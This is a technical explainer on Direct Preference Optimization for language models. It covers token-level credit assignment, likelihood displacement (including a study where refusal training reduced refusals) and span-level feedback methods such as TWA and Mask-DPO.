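Their derivation treats each token $a_t$ as an action that earns a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ in the state $s_t$, meaning all the text before it. An annotator's preference depends on the total reward of each output, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state, the highest expected reward that a model can still earn from there, after subtracting the penalty for departing from the reference model. It is zero once the output has ended. For the model $\pi^*$ that makes the best choice in every state, standard results in reinforcement learning give:

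$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The left side is the token's contribution to the DPO margin, multiplied by β. The right side is the token's advantage, which is its own reward plus the change it makes to the value of the rest of the output. When the advantages are added up over an output, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both outputs in a pair have the same prompt, so its value cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other, and the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

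In the train example, suppose the reference model always begins with "It arrives at" and then writes the right time in 60% of answers. The annotator now cares only about the time, so a right time earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With β = 0.1, the value is about 0.95 before the model writes the time, because a model that chose the right time almost every time would incur only a small penalty. The value becomes 1 after "15:55" and 0 after "15:45". The ideal DPO model therefore gives "15:55" a token reward of +0.05, "15:45" a token reward of −0.95, and every other token a reward of exactly zero.

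This is consistent with the gradient, because the pushes on "on" and "platform" can average out over many varied pairs. The pushes on the time add up in favour of the right time, because it appears more often in preferred outputs than in rejected ones. The pushes on the platform number balance if platforms 2 and 4 occur equally often with each time, but they favour the wrong platform if it usually appears with the right time.

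Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues found evidence that real models do something similar. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary to "250k" and the job to a "management position", and coloured each token by its DPO reward. The false details received low rewards, including the second one, even though it came after another error. The rewards for the other tokens changed little. In two more edited summaries, the false details "busted knee" and "iPhone" also received low rewards.

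The researchers also searched for outputs with a high total log-probability instead of sampling one token at a time. Under their theory, this is equivalent to searching for high reward. Keeping the five best candidates at each step raised the win rate against the preferred summaries in the test data by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse. The gain fits the theory, but it doesn't show whether the individual token rewards were accurate, since the search depends on their totals.

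Three coloured summaries are too few to show how often DPO finds the right tokens, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues call the results early signs that need larger studies. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a different pattern in a preference pair where DPO marked down several wrong tokens, including an incorrect "13", but otherwise gave nearly uniform rewards and missed subtler differences. This is only one example, chosen to support a competing method.

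Measurements over many tokens suggest that the rewards are very noisy. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, followed token rewards through a DPO run and found that the tokens with the largest rewards early on often did not have the largest rewards at the end. Rewards also fluctuated more where the reference model's next-token predictions were more uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

DPO also seems to tend to credit wording over content. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways of scoring outputs. One used the model's log-probabilities, as DPO does, and the other added a small layer that computes a score from the model's internal representation of the text. They could train both on the same data with the same loss, but the log-probability version relied more on superficial features of the tokens and often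 did worse, especially when the test outputs used different tokens from the training outputs.

### Different token rewards, same preferences

There is a more basic difficulty with treating token rewards as the annotator's reasons. Let $\Phi$ be any function of the text so far that is zero at the prompt and at the end of the output. Then the following change leaves every total the same:

$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

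The added terms cancel when summed, just as the values did. For example, one set of rewards might give −1 to "15:45" and zero to every later token, while another gives zero to "15:45" and −1 to the last token of the answer. Both sets predict the same preference between any two complete answers, so we can't tell them apart using whole-output labels, however many we collect.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on complete outputs may give arbitrary scores to unfinished ones. This matters for systems that use such a model to steer a frozen language model one token at a time. In their extreme example, the reward model assigns the entire reward to the last token, so the system writes every earlier token as if it had no guidance.

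DPO allows less freedom than this because its token rewards come from a model's probabilities, which must add up to one in every context. If a developer knew the preferences between all possible answers to a prompt, only one ideal model would fit them, and its token rewards would be fixed too. They would be the advantages derived above, although other rewards would explain the preferences equally well. Zhao and colleagues treat the DPO reward as a reproducible convention.

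Real datasets contain only a few answers per prompt, so different models can fit them equally well. In the worked pair, one model could get its whole margin of 5 from the times and another from the platform numbers. Both would have a loss of 0.47, but the first would have learned the correct time and the second the wrong platform. Training will produce the first model only if other pairs rule out the second or the network itself is biased towards the first.

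Some methods obtain token-level preferences from whole-output labels by adding an assumption. Rashid and colleagues train a reward model on unfinished outputs and assume that the beginning of a preferred output is also preferred. With enough data, the reward model then estimates how likely each beginning is to lead to a winning output. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the preferred output has the better token at each position, and corrects for the different text before each token. For the worked pair, both assumptions initially favour "platform 2" over "platform 4", so these methods also need other examples to correct the mistake.

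### From one update to a trained model

A DPO update on a single pair cannot separate the annotator's reason for the preference from the other differences between the outputs. This follows from the gradient and holds for any model and dataset. The trained model may still be good, because its quality depends on how thousands of such updates combine.

DPO often improves models despite its equal coefficients. Zhao and colleagues used DPO to train three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on the models' own answers, with a reward model picking the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. They repeated the largest model's training with a second reward model. In all four cases, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 5.8 to 11.1 points higher than the SFT baseline's. The baseline's score was the same whichever reward model chose the preferred answers, so the baseline evidently had not been trained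 on those answers. The comparison therefore shows that DPO training helped, but not how much of the gain came from the contrast with the dispreferred answers.

The same experiments suggest that distributing the update better across tokens can help even without finer labels. Se-DPO gives tokens different weights, which a small network computes from the size of each token's reward and the reference model's uncertainty. It beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.6 to 9.8 points. But on MT-Bench, which tests conversations of several turns, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 8.0 to 7.4 with one reward model and from 8.2 to 6.9 with the other.

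Equal coefficients can't by themselves explain why DPO did worse than SFT in some of the translation experiments, because SFT has them too. The first sum in the DPO gradient is the SFT update on the preferred output, multiplied by $c$. DPO adds this variable weight and the second sum, which makes the dispreferred output less likely. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can keep falling even while the preferred output also becomes less likely.

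## When the preferred output becomes less likely

Two models can have the same DPO loss but behave very differently. Suppose a model answers the train question in one of three ways. The table shows the probability of each answer before training and after two imaginary DPO runs on a pair with "15:55" as the preferred answer and "15:45" as the rejected one.

| Answer | Before training | After run A | After run B |
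|---|---|---|---|
| "15:55" (preferred) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| "15:45" (dispreferred) | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| "16:05" (not in the pair) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

In both runs the preferred answer goes from 1.25 times to 10 times as likely as the dispreferred one, so the loss falls by the same amount. But the model from run A is right 80% of the time, while the model from run B usually gives a wrong answer that wasn't in the training data.

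In run B, the loss decreases, but so does the average log-probability of the preferred outputs. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The displacement in run B would have been benign if the third answer had been "five to four".

Some fall in probability is normal. For outputs that the reference model itself would write, the average change in log-probability can't be positive:

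$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta(y)] = -\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

The KL divergence on the right measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference. It is zero only if the two are identical, so the average change is negative whenever training has changed the model. The preferred outputs must therefore become less likely on average if they are typical of what the reference model writes, which is roughly the case when the developer has just run SFT on them. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a similar argument that DPO inevitably makes preferred outputs less likely. That conclusion does not hold for every dataset, since the preferred answer becomes more likely in run A even though the average change there is −0.39.

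### Experiments with one-token answers

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can happen with a single prompt and one-token answers. Earlier researchers had blamed it on long outputs, large datasets, limited model capacity or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues gave models a statement and asked whether it was something the model would say. After SFT, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability at any stage of training.

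| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Similar tokens that gained | Different or opposite tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | " No" | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", " No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", " yes" | None |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

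When the two answers had opposite meanings, as in the third row, the probability went mostly to other spellings of the preferred answer. The harmful shifts were more common when the answers had similar meanings.

These harmful shifts were often temporary. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps, but after 25 steps most of the probability was on " no", with a space in front. In Gemma-2B, "No" itself ended up far more likely than before DPO. The early shifts still matter because developers usually train on each pair only a few times.

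### Why similar outputs fall together

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derived how one small DPO update changes the preferred output. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred outputs. Then:

$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;\propto\; \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

Raising the preferred output contributes the first term, and lowering the dispreferred one contributes the second. The preferred output becomes less likely if the gradients point in similar directions and the dispreferred output's gradient is sufficiently longer. For example, if the lengths are 1 and 1.5 and the cosine similarity is 0.9, the preferred output changes by 1 − 1.35 = −0.35 units. The dispreferred output changes by 1.35 − 2.25 = −0.9 units, so the margin still grows.

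Razin and colleagues traced this overlap to the way a model represents text. A model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token has its own list, the unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction given by the unembedding of "No" minus the unembedding of "Never".

Suppose the unembeddings have just one dimension, running from agreement to strong denial, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is −1, towards agreement. A move of one unit raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers those of "No" and "Never" by 1 and 2. If the probabilities of "Yes", "No" and "Never" start at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, they end at 0.78, 0.21 and 0.01. "No" is now more likely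 relative to "Never" than before, but the model usually outputs "Yes".

Razin and colleagues also proved that if training could change only the unembeddings, training on a single pair of one-token outputs would never make the preferred token less likely. With such a pair, displacement comes from changes to the hidden embedding, which all the tokens share.

For longer outputs, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. The researchers summarise their overlap in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

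$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2$$

Here $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the preferred and dispreferred outputs. The score has the same form as the gradient formula with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the preferred output will become less likely. The score is an approximation because the exact theory gives each pair of positions its own coefficient, and the researchers set them all to one.

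To test the CHES score, the researchers ranked the pairs in two preference datasets and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers, the preferred outputs' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores in every model they tested. It rose in the lowest-scoring groups. But CHES is also sensitive to length, and in many of the highest-scoring pairs the dispreferred output was much longer than the preferred one. For later experiments, they used a version that averages the embeddings instead of summing them.

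### When training on refusals reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for catastrophic displacement in a more realistic setting. They tried to increase refusals in two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to each of 435 unsafe prompts. The researchers preferred refusals to answers that complied, and used a reward model to choose when both answers refused or both complied. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts.

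The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the remaining prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so these drops did not come from a trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, which made the task much like preferring "No" to "Never". When asked for an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama originally gave two almost identical refusals, but after DPO it wrote the email. Refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of answers that complied.

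They had tried five learning rates and chosen the largest at which the loss still fell. It was 50 times the rate in the one-token experiments, so a lower rate might do less damage. They don't claim that catastrophic displacement happens everywhere, and they think displacement is often benign when DPO trains models to follow general instructions. *AIPO* (2024) reports such a case, in which a variant of DPO improved a model's performance while both outputs in the pairs became less likely.

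Whether displacement is harmful depends partly on how many good answers a prompt has. When an open question has many, probability that leaves one good answer may well go to another, but this is less likely for a mathematics problem, which has few. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Jian and colleagues found the same on GSM8K, where DPO after SFT reduced a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.3% to 35.4%. For a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell only from 50.5% to 49.6%.

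The starting model also matters, because the lost probability tends to go to the output that was already most likely. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. Jian and colleagues trained a model on right and wrong answers to "11 × 12 = ?", but left its most likely output out of the training data. The right answers became more likely and the wrong ones less likely, as intended, but the omitted output also became more likely. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, DPO can therefore reinforce a mistake that appears in none of the training pairs.

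### A separate problem from attribution

When an answer is one token long, the label can only refer to that token, so there is no attribution problem. Displacement can still occur, which makes it a separate reason that DPO can work poorly. Knowing exactly which token was wrong wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

Pairs that are ideal for attribution are also close to the worst case for displacement. A preference locates an error best when the two outputs are otherwise identical, but such outputs have very similar hidden embeddings. On the averaged version of CHES, where higher scores predict more displacement, two identical outputs score zero, which is the highest possible score when the two average embeddings have the same norm.

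*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that DPO can make the preferred output less likely in a very simple model that ignores word order and context. Suppose the preferred output is "arrives 15:55" and the dispreferred one is "arrives 15:45". DPO raises the logit of "15:55", lowers that of "15:45" and leaves that of "arrives" unchanged. As the probability of "15:55" approaches one, "arrives" becomes less likely, and the model ends up writing "15:55 15:55". Real language models use context, so the proof shows only that the failure is possible.

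The evidence from real models depends on how researchers measure similarity. Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that displacement is caused by pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one output into the other. When Razin and colleagues ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, the ranking did not predict which groups would cause displacement. But most of these pairs are separate answers to the same prompt, so the test probably included few near-copies.

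Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give more weight to interactions between pairs. In their experiment, one update on a single pair made the preferred output more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. When they updated on many pairs at once, many of the preferred outputs became less likely, which they attribute partly to similar meanings across the dataset. This doesn't conflict with the one-token results, because a single update may not show what happens later. Jian and colleagues followed one training run in which the probability of the preferred output rose slowly and then declined.

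### Adding an SFT term

The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred output to the DPO loss, so that training also directly raises that output's probability. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) does this for reasoning problems, dividing the SFT loss by the output's length. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term made the preferred outputs more likely and prevented the drop in refusals.

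But an SFT term doesn't guarantee a good model. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024), CPO, which combines an SFT loss with a version of DPO that drops the reference model, did worse than SFT in several of the translation experiments. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with DPO and an SFT term on 549 pairs about company filings. The preferred outputs stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the dispreferred outputs less likely. On two tasks that the preference data didn't cover, accuracy at extracting details from filings hardly changed, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 percentage points. Yuan didn't train a version without the SFT term, so it isn't clear what caused the loss, but keeping the preferred outputs likely didn't prevent it.

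An SFT term also trains the model to imitate the preferred outputs, which is a disadvantage if they are poor, as the old corrections were in the Amazon translation study.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed, applies pressure only when the preferred output falls below its original probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Positive}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

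The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 5$, the loss stays at 0.59 for run A in the opening example but rises to 0.72 for run B, which is worse than before training. But the penalty gives the developer one more setting to tune and makes it harder for the model to move away from a mediocre preferred output. It also doesn't control which other outputs gain probability.

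### Dropping similar pairs

Razin and colleagues favored changing the data. In the refusal experiment, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest averaged CHES scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rate more than it did with an SFT term. The preferred outputs still became less likely. For Llama, their log-probability fell by 27.7, compared with 48.1 on the full data. Filtering therefore seems to have made the displacement benign without stopping it.

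The filter left fewer than 20 of about 370 training pairs, and refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more than 15% of the pairs. Training on so few pairs also changes the model less, which may explain part of the benefit. But the researchers also tried a full set of more distinct pairs, taken from a range of other models, that each contrasted a refusal with an answer that complied. With this set, the preferred outputs became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop.

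Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue against discarding difficult pairs. They call a pair difficult when its two outputs have close quality ratings, whether or not their text is similar. When they ran DPO on equally large groups of pairs, it worked worst on the group with the closest ratings. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the easier pairs and then SFT on the preferred outputs of the difficult ones, which worked better than leaving the difficult pairs out. But when a pair's outputs are nearly identical, using SFT instead of DPO loses the contrast that shows where the error is.

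### Changing the training objective

Jian and colleagues combine SFT and DPO in a bilevel method, which nests one optimisation problem inside another. Before each DPO update, the method runs several steps of SFT on a copy of some of the parameters, then penalises the model for drifting from the result. It also penalises cases in which the dispreferred output has the longer gradient, because the preferred output's probability can fall only in those cases. On GSM8K, the method reached 49.3% with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 54.4% with the 1-billion-parameter one, about 4 to 5 points above SFT alone. The extra SFT steps require more compute and may account for some of the gain.

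*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes how DPO penalises departures from the reference model. The standard penalty uses the function $t \log t$, where $t$ is an output's current probability divided by its original one. This function is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. That is harmless when the penalty covers all possible outputs, because their probabilities must add up to one. But the DPO loss contains only the outputs in the dataset, and the researchers proved that it also fits an objective that penalises changes to those outputs alone. If some other output has at least as high a reward, the best model for that objective gives every output in the dataset at most about 37% of its original probability.

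Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest when the probability hasn't changed. In effect, it replaces the fixed β with β/t, so the pull back towards the reference model gets stronger as an output becomes less likely. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with the original model's:

| Passes over the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
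|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

With DPO, 99.6% of the preferred outputs that became less likely during the first pass continued to become less likely in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. Preferred outputs still became less likely with SquaredPO, but the decrease was smaller.

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline in the likelihood of preferred outputs, but its summaries were hardly better than the original model's. One reason may be that the researchers did not tune its settings. Another may be that its loss depends on $(\log t)/t$, where $t$ is an output's likelihood divided by its likelihood under the original model. This function peaks when $t$ is about 2.7, which for a 40-token output is an average increase of only 2.5% per token. Raising the preferred output's likelihood beyond that point narrows the margin.

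*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) targets the output that gains probability when the preferred output loses it. Its method generates the reference model's answer by always taking the most likely next token, and makes that answer less likely whenever the model being trained still ranks the preference pair wrongly. This counteracts the squeezing effect, but it penalizes the answer even when the answer is good.

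## Training on marked spans and steps

An SFT term or a data filter can limit displacement, but neither identifies which words in an output were wrong. If annotators mark those words, a developer can lower the probability of only those words. People suggested this well before DPO. In 2020 OpenAI trained a model to write summaries using preferences between whole summaries, a reward model and reinforcement learning. In *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) asked why the annotators couldn't simply select the bad tokens.

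An annotator who reads "Paris, the capital of Canada" wants the model to make "Canada" less likely at that point. nostalgebraist thought it was "needlessly convoluted" to convert this judgment about one word into a judgment of the whole text, as OpenAI did, and then use reinforcement learning to convert it back. nostalgebraist's alternative was to raise the likelihood of tokens marked good and lower that of tokens marked bad, though nostalgebraist expected that a related loss might work better in training. nostalgebraist thought OpenAI's approach made most sense if people can't judge quality token by token.

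*Correct Me If You Can* (2020) tested a similar idea in machine translation. Junior professional translators either corrected a system's translations or only marked the errors. Marking should take less work than correcting, and it still lets training reward some tokens and penalize others. Fine-tuning worked with both kinds of feedback, even though the translators often disagreed with one another.

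### How TWA treats each token

Training with Annotations (TWA), the span-based method that came first for English–German in the WMT experiment, also turns marks into a loss. Annotators mark characters and the model works with tokens, so the first step is to find the tokens that each mark covers. The example translation from the WMT data shows what happens next:

| Text | SFT | TWA |
|---|---|---|
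| "Give me" | Raises its probability | Raises its probability |
| "a story about" (marked) | Raises its probability | Lowers its probability |
| "a blessing in" | Raises its probability | Leaves it alone |
| "disguise" (marked) | Raises its probability | Lowers its probability |

Up to the first marked error, TWA uses the ordinary SFT loss (also known as cross-entropy). A translation without errors gets this loss throughout. For each marked span, TWA uses the unlikelihood loss on the probability of the span and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the error's severity. Unmarked tokens after an error have no loss at all. Leaving out any averaging over tokens, the loss for one translation is:

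$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TWA}} = -\sum_{t < t_1} \log p_t \;-\; \sum_{s} w_s \log(1 - P_s), \qquad P_s = \prod_{t \in s} p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given the source text and the tokens before it, $t_1$ is the position of the first marked token, and $w_s$ is the severity weight of span $s$.

The tokens that TWA leaves alone are off-trajectory, meaning they follow an error, in a context that the improved model should rarely produce. They can also contain unmarked errors. In the train example, an annotator might mark "15:45" where the model calculates it but not where the last sentence repeats it. SFT on that last sentence would teach the model the wrong time.

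But ignoring these tokens discards correct text. In the earlier example, where outputs have ten sentences and 90% of sentences are correct, about 65% of the correct sentences come before the first error. TWA would imitate these, while a strict filter would keep only 39% of the correct sentences. A method that skipped only the wrong sentences would imitate all the correct ones. In translation, where the source text determines most of the content, a good phrase after an error is often just as useful as one before it.

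### Blame within a marked span

A mark may cover several tokens, and the model may have had a real choice at only one of them. Suppose the model writes "dis" with probability 0.3 and then "guise" with probability 0.9. Its mistake was to begin the word, since "guise" is the normal way to finish it. The table shows how strongly three possible losses push down the logit of each token, ignoring severity weights:

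| Loss | Push on "dis" | Push on "guise" |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood for each token, −log(1 − *p*) | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Unlikelihood for the whole span, as in TWA | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Negative likelihood, log *p* | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With a separate unlikelihood loss for each token, the push equals the token's probability. "Guise" therefore gets three times as much blame as "dis", and the model might learn to begin the same wrong word and finish it differently. For the span-level loss, the push on a token's logit is:

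$$\frac{P_s}{1 - P_s}\,(1 - p_t)$$

The span's probability is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the fraction is about 0.37. Multiplying this fraction by 0.7 for "dis" and 0.1 for "guise" gives the pushes of 0.26 and 0.04. The penalty therefore falls mainly on "dis", the token that largely determined the word. Zhang and colleagues describe this as learning flexibly what to penalise within a span.

This division of blame depends on the model's confidence, so most of the blame can fall on a harmless token. If one mark covers a wrong word with a probability of 0.95 and a harmless word with a probability of 0.5, the harmless word gets ten times the push. Marking only the wrong word avoids this.

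Negative likelihood reverses the SFT loss. In the example it also puts most of the penalty on "dis", but it keeps pushing after the model has learned to avoid it. When the probability of "dis" has fallen to 0.01, negative likelihood still pushes its logit down by 0.99, while the span-level unlikelihood loss pushes by less than 0.01. This matters for translations by other systems, because they contain many errors that the model being trained would rarely make, and negative likelihood pushes hardest on those errors. Zhang and colleagues compared the two losses and used unlikelihood in TWA.

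Marking a short span also makes the unlikelihood loss much stronger. In TWA-seq, the loss applies to the whole translation and has almost no effect at average length. In TWA, on a three-token span with a probability of 0.8 per token, its effect is about as strong as that of SFT. The two methods therefore differ in both the strength and the location of the negative signal, and comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed.

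Zhang and colleagues also added TWA's components to SFT one at a time. The rule for off-trajectory tokens helped in only one of the two language pairs. In the other, TWA's gain over SFT must have come from how it treats the marked spans. The evidence for penalising marked errors is therefore more consistent than the evidence for ignoring the tokens that follow them.

### Masking sentences in DPO

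The same approach works with preference pairs. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make fewer false statements. The model wrote several answers to each of about 8,000 questions, and a second model, ANAH-v2, judged whether each sentence was true. For each question, the researchers used the answer with the highest share of true sentences as the preferred one and the answer with the lowest share as the rejected one.

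Ordinary DPO raises the false sentences in the preferred answer and lowers the true ones in the dispreferred answer. Mask-DPO removes both from the loss. Let $\Delta(s)$ be the change in a sentence's log-probability since training began, given all the text before it. Then:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{\text{true } s \,\in\, y_w} \Delta(s) \;-\; \sum_{\text{false } s \,\in\, y_l} \Delta(s)\Big]\Big)$$

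Mask-DPO raises the probability of true sentences in the preferred answer and lowers the probability of false sentences in the dispreferred one. It leaves the other sentences out of the loss but keeps them in the text that the model reads. Unlike TWA, it still raises the probability of a true sentence that follows a false one.

The researchers tested the models on 177 questions about topics that the training data did not cover. They measured the share of true statements with ANAH-v2, which had also labelled the training data, and with FactScore, a separate method.

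| Training | Who wrote the answers in the pairs | ANAH-v2 | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| DPO | The model itself | 68.44% | 23.43% |
| Mask-DPO | The model itself | 77.53% | 25.56% |
| Mask-DPO | Another model, InternLM2-7B | 59.43% | 21.33% |
| Mask-DPO | The model itself, with a reference document for preferred answers only | 39.43% | 16.16% |

The second and third rows differ only in the mask, so comparing them is a close test of attribution. The mask added 9.1 points on ANAH-v2 and 2.1 on FactScore. The FactScore result is better evidence, because ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data and a model can learn to satisfy the judge that labelled its data.

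Plain DPO achieved about two thirds of the total improvement on both measures, so coarse labels were quite useful. But these labels came from counting true and false sentences, which probably made them more consistent than a person's overall impression of two answers. Gu and colleagues compared Mask-DPO with DPO and several existing models, but not with SFT on the preferred answers, so the results don't show how much the contrast within each pair contributed.

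Across the test questions, the original model wrote 461 true sentences and 476 false ones. After DPO it wrote about 447 true and 206 false, and after Mask-DPO 548 true and 161 false. DPO improved accuracy by removing false sentences, while Mask-DPO also led the model to write more true ones. We would expect this if DPO had been suppressing correct material in the dispreferred answers.

Some of Mask-DPO's gain may also come from extra imitation of true sentences. When both answers begin with the same true sentence, the gradients from the two copies cancel in DPO. Mask-DPO ignores the copy in the dispreferred answer, so the other copy raises the sentence's probability, and the method works partly like SFT on true sentences.

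On a different task, writing biographies, Mask-DPO raised the FactScore from 30.3% to 39.4%. The model became more accurate by making fewer claims. The average number of false facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, and the number of true ones fell from 16.8 to 12.2.

### When the source of the answers matters more

The choice of training answers affected Mask-DPO more than the mask did. When trained with sentence labels on off-policy pairs written by InternLM2-7B, the model scored 59.43% on ANAH-v2, compared with 68.44% after ordinary DPO on its own answers.

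The variant with reference documents did worse still. A relevant document should have improved the preferred answers, but training on them made the model less accurate than before. It also wrote 2,224 sentences on the test questions instead of 937. Gu and colleagues blame the difference between the prompts for the preferred and dispreferred answers. The model probably learned to give the kind of detail found in the documents without having the documents to rely on. Every sentence that training made more likely was true according to ANAH-v2, so more accurate marks would not have solved the problem.

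The choice of judge also mattered. FactTune, an earlier method, also uses ordinary DPO but picks its pairs with FactScore. When Gu and colleagues applied it to the same starting model, it reached 56.83% on ANAH-v2, 11.6 points below their own unmasked DPO. On FactScore the difference was only 0.8 points.

Finer labels reduced the amount of data needed. Mask-DPO trained on one question per topic instead of three scored 69.03% on ANAH-v2, about the same as DPO trained on the full dataset. Topic variety also mattered, as training on all three questions for only a third of the topics gave only 65.04%.

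### Rewards for sentences

Researchers had already used finer feedback in reinforcement learning. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model gives one score to a finished output, and the training algorithm attaches it to the last token. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) attached a separate reward to the last token of each sentence or part of a sentence.

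The algorithm, PPO, adjusts each token's probability according to the rewards that come after it. A penalty for a false sentence therefore affects the tokens in that sentence and, usually less strongly, the tokens before it, but not the tokens in later sentences. A small penalty on every token also keeps the model close to its starting point.

Their first experiment changed little except the position of the reward. They trained GPT-2 large, an early language model, to continue text from the web without becoming toxic. An automatic classifier rated toxicity from 0 to 1. The whole-output reward was 1 minus the rating of the finished text. The sentence-level reward was the change in the rating when the model added a sentence:

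$$r_j = \text{toxicity}(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - \text{toxicity}(y_1, \dots, y_j)$$

When these rewards are added up, the intermediate ratings cancel. The total equals the whole-output reward plus a constant, so both versions favour the same outputs and differ only in when the rewards are given.

Sentence-level rewards still worked better than whole-output rewards. Across prompts, the average toxicity rating of the most toxic of four sampled continuations fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with whole-output rewards and 0.081 with sentence-level rewards. Sentence-level rewards also reduced toxicity faster during training and kept the text more fluent by an automatic measure. This is some of the clearest evidence that locating a fault can help by itself, although the classifier also had to rate every unfinished text. The continuations were at most 48 tokens long, so even short outputs benefited.

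The second experiment used human feedback on long answers to factual questions. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, false statements and missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model for each kind of error, then used all three to train T5-large, a small language model. They scored irrelevance for each part of a sentence and falsehood for each sentence, but they needed a score for the whole answer to account for missing information.

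They compared this with RLHF on preferences between whole answers. Annotators found fewer errors of both marked kinds with fine-grained rewards. Training on whole-answer preferences made the model more factual than SFT did, but also more irrelevant and repetitive. Annotators also compared overall quality in 200 test cases. They favoured the fine-grained model in 61 (30.5%) and the model trained on whole-answer preferences in 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about three times in ten.

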